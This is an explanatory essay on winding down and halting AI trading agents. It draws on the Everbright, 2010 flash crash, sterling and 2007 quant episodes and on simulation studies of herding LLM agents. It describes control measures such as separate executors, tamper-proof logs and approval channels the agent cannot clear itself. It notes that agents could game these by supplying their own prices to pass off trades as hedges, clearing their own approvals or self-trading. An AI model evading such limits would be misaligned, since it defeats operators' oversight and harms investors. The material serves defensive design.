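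The wind-down succeeded in reducing the firm's risk, but the people who bought the futures and ETF units did not know that a software fault had caused the morning's rise. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* records that the exchange repeatedly pressed the firm to explain itself in public, including just before trading resumed at 1 p.m. A rumour about a 7-billion-yuan mistake at Everbright had spread by 11:47, but at 12:42 the firm's board secretary denied it. The firm made its announcement at 14:19, after the index had lost nearly all of its gain. Small investors who had bought during the rise could not sell until the next trading day, and most of them had no way to hedge.

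The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) ruled that the hedging was insider trading and had earned the firm 87.2 million yuan (CNN Money, *China Everbright fined for insider trading*, 2013). The final penalty was 523 million yuan and lifetime industry bans for four managers (Cai, *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, 2013). The 523 million yuan consists of the confiscated profit and a fine five times as large.

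Everbright described the afternoon trades as a hedge against the risk of the shares it had bought that morning. The firm had a written rule that traders should hedge when a system failure caused abnormal trades. According to press reports cited by 张, the trader followed this rule before lunch, and the insider-trading finding concerned the afternoon trades, which the managers had ordered.

Yang Jianbo, who ran the trading unit and was one of the four banned managers, sued the regulator. A Beijing court rejected the case in December 2014 (Cai, 2014), and a higher court later upheld the ruling, according to Shine's *Ex-broker loses 2nd conviction appeal*. Investors who had lost money won compensation from Everbright. 鲍 (2023, *证券内幕交易损害赔偿的公私法协作*) calls their claim the only successful one of its kind in China.

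The firm could have announced the fault before 1 p.m. and hedged afterwards. The index fell about 3% between the start of afternoon trading and the announcement. If it had fallen that far before the firm could hedge, the loss on 7.27 billion yuan of shares would have been about 225 million yuan, less than half the penalty.

The portfolio-level test from the section on the orderly halt would have approved all of Everbright's afternoon trades because they reduced risk. The test doesn't consider what the other side of a trade knows. A wind-down plan should therefore also require that, if the reason for the halt isn't public and could move prices, the agent hold its positions until someone responsible for legal compliance approves the trades. This will rarely matter for a retail account, but it could for an agent large enough to move a market by mistake.

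### The limits and the failures they prevent

The table sets out the limits for the bank trade.

| Limit | In the bank trade | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of actions | Cancel orders, sell Southern, sell Northern | New positions that the agent calls hedges |
| Size budget | 600 shares in total, counting both stocks | Faulty logic that keeps selling |
| Loss budget | Freeze once the account has lost $300 since the halt | A series of permitted trades that keep losing money |
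| Price bounds | At least $49.80 for Southern and $49.70 for Northern | Selling at any price when buyers have withdrawn |
| Expiry | 15 minutes | Waiting for a loss to recover |
| Separate executor | A simple program that alone can send orders | An agent that ignores or reinterprets its limits |
| Independent position record | Fills confirmed by the broker | Selling shares that the account has already sold |
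| Log | Every request, refusal and fill, stored where the agent can't change it | A wind-down that nobody can check or take over |
| Human approval | The operator, or a named deputy, for anything not on the list | Improvised trades |

The size budget covers both stocks because selling one share of either Northern or Southern closes the gap between the legs by one share. With the bug described earlier, the agent would still have sent its repeated orders, but the executor would not have sold more than 600 shares.

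Together, the size budget and price bounds cap the cost of the wind-down trades. Selling 600 shares for at least $49.70 each gives up no more than $180 compared with a price of $50. Neither these limits nor the loss budget caps losses on the positions still open. Once the account has lost $300, the executor stops trading, but the remaining shares can keep losing value. The loss budget's purpose is to signal that the plan isn't working and a person needs to take over.

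A price bound can be fixed in advance or move with the market. A fixed bound of $49.80 may block every sale if the price falls to $49.50. A moving bound, such as 0.4% below the latest price, drops as the price falls, so it can allow sales at lower and lower prices. If each of ten sales pushes the price down by the full 0.4%, the total fall is almost 4%. The executor can use both, with the moving bound to reject bad individual prices and a lower fixed bound to end the selling.

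Expiry works best when the broker enforces it by cancelling any order still open at the deadline. Then the authority ends even if the operator's software has crashed. The executor should stop sending new orders shortly before the deadline so that it has time to confirm which orders filled.

The program that sends orders has to enforce the limits itself. Everbright had set a limit of 80 million yuan before trading began, but its order program didn't apply it. Staff also must not be able to switch a limit off in a hurry, as the LME's staff did with the nickel price bands.

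Everbright also shows why a log should be outside the control of the people and programs it describes. According to press reports in 张's case study, investigators found that programmers had changed the trading software four times during the night after the incident, possibly to shift the blame to an outside supplier. A log stored elsewhere would have shown what the original program did. Such a log is also routinely useful to a person taking over a frozen account, who needs to know which orders the agent asked for and which the executor refused.

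### Counting orders together

A limit on the size of each order is easy to get around, even by accident. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested trading limits on a simulated exchange. One check rejects any order for more than twice the quantity that normally waits at the best prices. Suppose this quantity is 20 lots (a lot is a market's standard trading unit), so the limit is 40. The check rejects an order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each, which put the same total into the market. A cumulative cap of 40 lots, which adds each new order to those already waiting, accepts the first four and rejects the fifth.

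In one experiment, a scripted trader placed six 10-lot orders on one side of the market to push the price, traded two lots on the other side, then cancelled what was left. It repeated this throughout 40 simulated sessions. The single-order check did not change its average profit, while the cumulative cap turned the profit into a loss.

That result depends on an assumption about how strongly prices react to waiting orders. When the reactions were fitted to a day of trading in Intel and Microsoft shares, the cap removed only about 40% of the largest gain from this kind of manipulation that the search programs could find. The evidence so far comes from a simulator.

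A wind-down budget has to count filled orders as well as waiting ones. An order stops counting toward a cap on waiting orders once it fills, so an agent with a 10-lot cap could sell 10 lots at a time all afternoon. Nandi and colleagues separately limit the size of the account's position. In a wind-down, the executor can add up everything that has filled since the halt and everything still waiting, across all the accounts and venues the agent uses.

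Everbright's orders passed a real exchange's single-order checks in the same way. They averaged about 900,000 yuan each, and the Shanghai Stock Exchange said every one complied with its price and quantity rules. To the exchange's systems, the 7 billion yuan of purchases looked much like 100,000 customers each buying 70,000 yuan of shares. Everbright was better placed to add up the orders because it could see that they all came from one program.

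Cumulative limits can also hinder legitimate trading. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker in the experiments, the full set of checks reduced its matched purchases and sales by about 15%. The cumulative cap caused only 9 of the 89 rejections, so most of the reduction came from other rules, mainly one against spreading orders over several prices. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had to buy 40 lots, and the cap reduced the share it completed by about five percentage points. A wind-down is more like Haiku's task, so a tight cap could leave some of the position unsold at the deadline.

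The same experiments compared a written instruction with an enforced limit. With neither, Sonnet traded against its own waiting orders, which can look like market manipulation, in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct lowered this to 2 of 30, and the software checks lowered it to zero.

The count of self-trades was certain to be zero, because the software rejects any order that would trade against another order from the same account. An agent's clean record under strict limits is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without them. An operator who sees 50 wind-downs without a breach has evidence that the executor works, but not that the agent deserves more authority.

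### Approval steps that don't stop the agent

Human approval for unlisted actions works only if the agent can't give the approval itself. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines 26 systems in which language models trade options or help people trade them, including the agent interfaces of eight brokers.

| Approval before an order | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
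| A step that the agent can clear, that is off by default, or that a setting removes | 7 |
| A person must approve every order | 3 |
| The model only gives advice | 4 |
| The model can only veto trades that other software proposes | 2 |

The study does not separately count systems in which the agent can clear its own approval step, but the broker tastytrade's interface is one. Before placing an order, the agent must do a trial run, which gives it a code to submit with the real order within 60 seconds. The same agent can request and use the code, so nobody else looks at the trade, though the step may catch an order that changed by mistake between the trial and the submission.

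Wang and Saxena scored the systems from documentation and code, without testing them in live trading. They also chose nine of the 26 to cover a range of designs, so the table doesn't show how common each arrangement is. Among the other 17, which include every broker interface and every widely followed open-source project they found, 13 could trade without a person's approval.

Even a mandatory approval step can fail if the person approving sees only the order. Suppose an agent has sold a put option, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the holder asks. It has also bought a put that lets it sell 100 shares at $95 each. It received $1 a share for the pair, so the most it can lose is $400. If the halted agent starts its wind-down by selling the $95 put, the possible loss rises to about $9,900, less whatever it received for that put. The order would pass a reduce-only rule because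 it only sells something the account owns, and it brings in cash, so a person in a hurry could easily approve it.

Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker calculate the largest possible loss and show it to the person approving the order, through a channel that the agent doesn't control. The approval should apply only to that exact order. They found that only four of the 22 systems able to place orders calculated a maximum loss and enforced a limit on it. Ten had some limit outside the language model, but limiting an order's size is not enough. Of the 13 systems in which losses could be unlimited, four had such a limit.

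The options example also shows how an outsider could exploit an agent's judgement. Someone could publish an article pointing out, correctly, that protective options usually expire worthless. An agent deciding for itself how to wind down might read it and sell the protective put first. If a closed list set the order of the trades, the article would not change that order.

### When the list doesn't cover the situation

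The strongest objection to a closed list is that nobody can foresee every market condition. Suppose that after the halt, the broker has no more Southern shares to lend and rejects the agent's short sale. The plan's next step is to sell the unmatched Northern shares, but the exchange has suspended trading in Northern. The agent can't take any action on its list, and the account keeps its $30,000 bet. A capable agent might see that selling short a fund of bank shares would remove much of the risk. Everbright had a similar problem on a much larger scale. If its only permitted action had been to sell the shares it had bought, China's rules would have left it exposed until the next trading day.

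The agent could instead hold the positions and call a person. The risk depends mainly on the size of the position and the time until someone answers. With a daily volatility of 2%, the standard deviation of the change in value over half an hour is about $170 for the $30,000 bet and about $55,000 for an unhedged $10 million position. The small account can tolerate the wait, and a firm with the large position can afford to pay someone to be on call.

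The person also has to know enough to decide. The Shanghai Stock Exchange phoned Everbright's managers and its head of compliance within about two minutes of the first faulty order. Some were out of the office, and the others didn't know what had happened. The firm didn't tell the exchange until noon that its trading system might be at fault.

A second possibility is to approve alternatives in advance. The plan could allow the agent to sell short up to $30,000 of a named bank fund if neither bank's shares can be traded. Like the index futures suggested earlier for a mixed basket of shares, this short sale would probably remove much, but not all, of the risk. The operator can check that the trade is legal and test the order beforehand, when there is no hurry.

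However, alternatives can fail together. During the US market turmoil of August 2015, options on an ETF stopped trading whenever the ETF did, so they could not serve as a backup. A good alternative trades on a different venue or depends on different prices. Each alternative also adds paths to test. A plan with three steps and three possible actions at each step has 27 combinations, and that complexity may introduce errors.

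The third option is to give the agent some discretion within firm limits. The agent could propose any trade in a set of approved instruments, and the executor would accept it if it passed the portfolio-level test and stayed within the remaining budgets. The executor would have to use its own prices and correlations, because an agent that could supply them could make almost any trade look like a hedge.

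A small budget limits the harm from a poor choice. Suppose the agent may open at most $10,000 of new positions to offset the $30,000 bet. If it finds a perfect hedge, the risk falls by a third. If the executor's estimates are wrong and the agent picks an equally volatile share unrelated to banks, the risk rises by only about 5%. But the limits cover only what the executor can measure, so they would have allowed Everbright's afternoon trades if the budget had been large enough.

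The best default is for the agent to hold its positions and call a person, because this adds no new positions and works even when the agent is at fault. Pre-approved alternatives suit problems the operator can name in advance, such as a closed venue or a shortage of shares to borrow. Giving the agent discretion is worth the extra risk only when nobody can respond before the exposure becomes dangerous and the reason for the halt casts no doubt on the agent. An overnight exchange failure that affects an options book might meet both conditions.

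The objection is correct that a closed list will sometimes block a good trade. When the list lacks a needed action, the agent may have to hold its existing positions for longer, a risk that an immediate halt also carries. Under an open-ended instruction, the agent could add to that risk by opening new positions of any size. After each case the list didn't cover, the operator can decide whether to add the missing action before the agent trades again.

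## What happens when many systems stop or sell at once

An agent that holds its positions and calls a person makes no new trades, but other traders may have been relying on its orders. Suppose ten market makers each offer to buy 1,000 shares at $49.99, another 1,000 at $49.98, and so on at each cent below. Someone who sells 20,000 shares pushes the price down to $49.98. If eight of the ten have halted, the same sale pushes it down to $49.90. The two still trading have each bought 10,000 shares instead of 2,000, so they may reach their limits and halt as well.

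When an agent sells its holdings as part of an orderly halt, it lowers their price, and anyone else who holds the same assets loses money. These losses may trigger further halts, and if those also involve selling, the price falls again.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US stock index futures fell by about 5% in five minutes and recovered over the next ten. The rapid sale of 75,000 futures, described in the section on how fast to stop, helped start the fall. Other traders then halted, which made the fall worse, especially in individual shares.

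The official inquiry, CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, studied both the orders waiting at the exchanges and the reasons firms gave for stopping. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the inquiry from inside the SEC. On the morning of May 6, traders had orders waiting to buy about 100,000 of the futures. By 2:40 p.m. only 15,000 were left, and a few minutes later there were about 1,000.

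At 2:45:28 CME's system automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, as Duffy (2010) of CME told the US Senate. The price then recovered, although the large seller still had about half its contracts to sell. This suggests that the main problem by then was a lack of buyers, and that pausing trading for everyone in that market gave them time to return, though they might have returned without the pause.

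Many shares did worst after the futures had begun to recover. Schapiro (2011), who then chaired the SEC, said in *Remarks Before the Investment Company Institute's General Membership Meeting* that more than 300 securities fell by over 60%, some to a penny, and that more than 20,000 trades were later cancelled. She said the official report had found that many large firms' automated systems made matters worse by pausing when prices fell suddenly.

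The firms told the inquiry that they had reached limits on their positions, losses, risk or computer systems. Many also couldn't tell whether the prices they saw were real. Firms with bad data had to stop, and even those with good data didn't want to trade in that market. Each of these is a sensible reason for an immediate halt.

Trading in Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, is an example of how the halts may have cost other people money. One minute its shares were down 23% for the day, and the next they were down 36%. Berman calculated that $25 million of buying at the first price would have absorbed the next minute's sales. The shares rose by more than 25% over the following five minutes. A market maker who had halted with no position lost only a chance to profit. Whoever sold at the bottom bore the loss, so it would not appear in any calculation of the market maker's own loss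 from halting.

The halts contributed to the fall in prices, and so did heavy selling by high-frequency traders, firms that trade automatically within fractions of a second. But the inquiry convinced Berman that part of the trouble came from firms pausing at different times and in different ways. The SEC responded with pauses that apply to everyone trading a particular share. These can still undo a hedge if one leg is paused while the other keeps trading, as happened in August 2015.

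### Sterling in October 2016

Shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in under a minute. *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report from the BIS, which central banks own, reconstructs the fall from trading records. CME's futures exchange had automatic halts, but the main platforms for spot trading, in which currencies change hands almost immediately, did not.

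| UK time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins with the pound at $1.26 |
| 00:07:15 | The pound reaches $1.24, and CME pauses its futures for ten seconds |
| 00:07:29 | The futures reach their lowest permitted price for the day |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20, and several spot platforms run out of buy orders |
| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491 on one of the main platforms |
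| 00:09:29 | CME halts the futures for two minutes |
| About 00:20 | The price settles 2.2% below where it started |

Some spot market makers use the futures both to set their prices and to hedge. When CME paused, they lost a source of prices and couldn't sell futures against the pounds they were buying. Many firms then halted their own trading for two to 30 minutes, and often a manager had to approve the restart. Requiring approval is a good precaution for one firm, and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority now expects it, but it keeps buyers out of the market for longer.

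Other systems were selling at the same time. Dealers who had traded options needed to sell pounds as the price fell, just as the options dealer in earlier sections had to buy shares as they rose. Some of their customers had left stop-loss orders. Together, these two groups could have needed to sell up to £3.5 billion at the lowest prices. Only about £2 billion changed hands on CME and the main spot platform in the ten minutes around the fall, so many of these sales probably never took place.

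It is hard to tell how much of the fall the CME pause caused. Spreads in the spot market widened sharply when the pause began, but the price had just dropped very quickly, and BIS couldn't separate the two effects. A Bank of England working paper, *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, found that the selling was large enough to explain the first part of the fall but not the rest. The unexplained part is equally consistent with a harmful pause and with the firms' own halts. *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode* (2018), a Bank Underground post by Bank of England staff, adds that the people on duty at that hour may have had lower risk limits, but it doesn't identify which explanation matters most.

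US government bond prices also swung violently for a few minutes in October 2014, but CME did not halt the futures, and spreads stayed fairly narrow. The comparison is rough, because that happened on a busy morning, when many more traders were available.

The withdrawals seem to have protected the firms that withdrew. No large financial institution lost a material amount, and many said they were content to have missed the chance to buy cheaply. BIS warns that if firms respond by halting even sooner next time, the result could be "individually rational but undesirable at an aggregate level".

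The dealers who kept trading had trouble hedging. The FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* found that dealers in currency derivatives could hedge only 31% of their client trades. Hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency firms replaced some of the missing buyers, but not enough to stop the fall. Other firms kept quoting throughout, but at wider spreads. Before halting completely, a market-making agent could also keep quoting but offer to buy less and at a lower price, which would limit its risk while still giving sellers a buyer.

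A halt can also lead directly to forced selling. In March 2011, some retail currency brokers shut their systems for a routine daily break while the yen was rising. According to the BIS, their customers couldn't add money or close positions during the break, so they couldn't prevent automatic stop-losses. The yen rose about 4% in 25 minutes.

### The hedge funds of August 2007

Several well-known hedge funds lost large sums in the week of August 6, 2007, although they were designed to be unaffected by the overall market. They used computer models to choose shares to buy and shares to sell short, in roughly equal amounts. The funds lost heavily on August 7 and 8, even though the stock market barely moved. Press reports put their losses for the month to that point at 5% to 30%.

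Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, suggest that one or more large quantitative funds had quickly closed their positions, perhaps to meet a margin call on unrelated investments. Other funds used similar models and so held many of the same shares.

Suppose two funds each have $10 million of capital and hold the same positions. Each has borrowed enough to own $40 million of one group of shares and is short $40 million of another. The first fund closes everything, selling the shares it owns and buying back the ones it is short. This lowers the first group's prices by 1% and raises the second group's by 1%. The second fund loses $400,000 on each side, a total of 8% of its capital, even though the average share price hasn't changed.

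Closing both legs of a hedge at the same pace protects the fund doing the closing, but it moves both prices against anyone else with the same hedge. A second fund with that hedge has no protection against the first fund's exit, even if its book is well hedged against the market.

If the second fund now cuts its own positions, it passes some of the loss on to a third and may end up with a larger loss itself. On August 10 prices moved much of the way back to their earlier levels, and funds that had reduced their positions missed part of the recovery. If three quarters of the price change reverses, a fund that kept all its positions regains $600,000, and one that closed half of them regains $300,000. But the fund could not have known that prices would reverse, and with so much borrowed money, a few more days like the first would have ruined it.

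Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the previous day's worst performers and sold short the best. The amount held in each stock, as a share of the portfolio, was

−(*Rᵢ* − *Rₘ*) / *N*

where *Rᵢ* is the stock's return on the previous day, *Rₘ* is the average return and *N* is the number of stocks. The minus sign means that the strategy buys stocks that did worse than average. It makes money if they recover and loses if someone keeps selling them. In the simulation it lost money in the same week as the real funds.

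A follow-up by Khandani and Lo (2011), also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, used records of individual trades. It found signs of a short unwinding on August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the market open until 1 p.m. There were also signs that market makers reduced their activity from August 8, which would have made further sales more damaging. The quick partial recovery supports the idea that sales had pushed prices away from their usual levels. The evidence is indirect, and the study does not establish who sold first.

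### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

Trading agents that use the same language model may act even more alike than the hedge funds did. Wang and Saxena tested this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) as part of FARSIGHT, a framework for rating the safety of trading-agent designs. They measured how three models trade, then put hundreds of agents that behave the same way into a simulated market.

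The models were gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each made 324 decisions about a holding of 300 shares. In half the cases, the model also saw an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. In nearly every sale, the model sold all 300 shares.

The models differed more when they saw only prices. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its holding was already losing money. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall but sometimes sold when it had a loss.

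The simulated market trades one stock, worth $100 a share, for an hour. Value traders buy whenever the price is below $100. They buy 80 shares per second for each dollar of discount, so the price falls until their buying matches the selling. A seller of 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 per second, which should lower the price by about $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%.

Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, about as long as one widely used design takes to make one. Four hundred agents therefore own 120,000 shares, the same number as in the ten-minute sale. After the fake report, though, DeepSeek's agents sell within four minutes, and the price falls by 9.6%. Selling at an even pace over four minutes would lower it by only about 6%. The rest of the fall probably comes from large orders that happen to arrive together, since the simulation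 makes the price more sensitive to selling when it is already volatile.

Wang and Saxena tried three shocks: the fake report, the ten-minute sale, and a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes that resembles the 2010 crash. They also tested three controls that work outside the model:

- A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, defined as more than three standard deviations of the normal price change over 60 seconds.
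- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position, and never lets it hold more than 300 shares.
- A source check lets an agent act on news only if a second source confirms it.

The table gives the average largest fall in price over 50 runs with DeepSeek's decisions.

| Agents and controls | Fake report | Ten-minute sale | Five-minute sale |
|---|---|---|---|
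| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With the freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| With the loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| With the source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| With all three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze on its own prevented all the extra damage in both sales, because it stopped the agents before most of them could sell. Gemini's agents had added less to these falls, and Luna's had added nothing.

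### Freezing agents compared with selling their shares

The loss limit halts an agent without selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold the shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to push other agents past the 3% loss, and their sales then did the same to more agents.

The fall was so large because the agents sold faster than the value traders could respond. In calm conditions, each share sold in the simulation lowers the price by $0.0004. If 400 agents reach their limits together and sell 120,000 shares within a second, the price drops by $48, or more if the market is already volatile. The 50 runs that escaped were probably those in which Luna's agents faced the ten-minute sale, because that sale lowered the price by less than 3% on average.

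The freeze could not prevent this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With both the freeze and the stop-loss orders in place, the price still collapsed in all 150 runs of the five-minute sale.

These results are a strong warning against giving many accounts the same stop-loss, but real stop-losses would trigger at more varied times. The agents seem to start with about the same purchase price, so they reach a 3% loss at nearly the same moment. Real customers buy on different days, and so at different prices. Wang and Saxena didn't test how much this variation would help.

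A slow wind-down might also avoid the collapse. Based on the rate at which value traders buy, the price would fall about 0.4% if 400 agents sold their shares evenly over an hour, and about 4% if 4,000 did. The study tested a much faster version, in which each agent split its sale into four orders over four minutes. This prevented crashes after the fake report with 200 agents but not with 400.

An operator can choose how fast its own agent sells but usually doesn't know how many others are selling. Société Générale kept its sales below 10% of trading in 2008. If ten firms follow the same limit on the same day, they could account for all the selling in a single share.

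Differences between agents help up to a point. When each agent had its own decision interval of between one and ten minutes, the fake report crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100% before. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Faster decisions made the fall after the five-minute sale worse, and it reached 35.9% when agents decided every 60 seconds.

The US price bands gave little protection. In 300 runs of the fake report with 200 or 400 agents, they never triggered a pause. The agents sold slowly enough that the five-minute average price used to set the bands fell along with the market price.

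### False halts and untested cases

A sensitive freeze will sometimes stop agents unnecessarily. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It stopped the Gemini agents 2.4 times, because they traded more and moved the price themselves. At ten minutes each, the Gemini freezes would take up about 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the trigger to five standard deviations reduced the averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and weakened protection only slightly when the freeze was combined with the loss limit.

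These false halts do little harm in the simulation because every agent only owns shares in one company, so a freeze leaves it with the same shares and breaks no hedge. In the bank trade, though, a ten-minute freeze would leave the account with its $30,000 bet. If bank shares fell by 9.2% during the freeze, as the price did in the five-minute sale, the account would lose about $2,760. An agent that is partway through a hedge for 24 minutes of every calm hour would face this risk often.

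The price in the main simulation also returns to $100 within the hour, so an agent that keeps its shares always recovers its loss. Wang and Saxena also ran a version in which bad news was true and the share permanently lost 8% of its value. Without controls, the agents sold far below the new value, and their owners were 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if the agents had kept their shares. With the freeze and loss limit, the price stayed close to the new value. They didn't test a price that keeps falling for days.

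More importantly, the value traders never halt, but in 2010 many of the firms that would normally have bought stopped trading. When Wang and Saxena halved the value traders' buying, the five-minute sale lowered the price by 18.4% even without any agents, twice as much as before. The benefit of a freeze therefore depends on whether it mainly stops buyers or sellers.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash also depends on the depth of the market. The simulated share is thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash. That is about 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood had reported by September, but they would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

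None of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed describes a halt that works without waiting for the language model. Seven have published code, none of which enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. These are research projects that don't send orders to a broker, so a company using one would have to add those controls itself. If it adds only a broker connection, a halt may have to wait four minutes for the agent's next decision.

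### A kill switch for the whole market

In a speech in June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said that AI trading agents might respond alike to the same events and make a crisis worse (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and a BIS research centre to simulate how an agent's design affects this herding. Breeden said the work could also examine whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a crash.

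Breeden's speech contains no proposal or timetable for kill switches, although the headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* mentions them. Breeden said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for less risky work such as research. The simulations were under way before the speech. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told a parliamentary committee about its tests in April and rejected the committee's criticism that it was waiting to see what happened.

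After Knight Capital's losses in 2012, the SEC supported kill switches on trading platforms, but *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, an article on the news site Risk.net, reported that industry experts thought efforts to shut down rogue algorithms could backfire.

That warning is a weak argument against switching off a single faulty firm. Knight's router was sending millions of unwanted orders, and other firms could handle Knight's normal business. The warning is a much stronger argument against a switch that stops many firms at once. Such a switch can prevent a crash if most of the halted agents are selling, as in the FARSIGHT simulation, but if many of them are market makers, it could create the shortage of buyers that made the 2010 crash so damaging.

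A switch that stopped only AI agents would also need a way to identify them. A broker may know which accounts belong to agents, but an exchange receives only orders. The authority might then have only minutes to find out whether the agents were mostly buying or selling. A switch that stopped everyone would not need this information, but it would have to cover linked markets too. Otherwise it could repeat what happened in October 2016, when trading in sterling futures stopped but spot trading continued.

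Even a complete stop would leave accounts with unfinished hedges and payments due. The authority could postpone margin calls, as the London Metal Exchange partly did for nickel, or let agents complete their hedges. Letting them complete their hedges could start a new wave of selling. If 10,000 accounts each had to sell the last 600 Southern shares at $50, they would place $300 million of sell orders at once. The authority would have to let them trade in turns, and the accounts that traded last would stay unhedged the longest.
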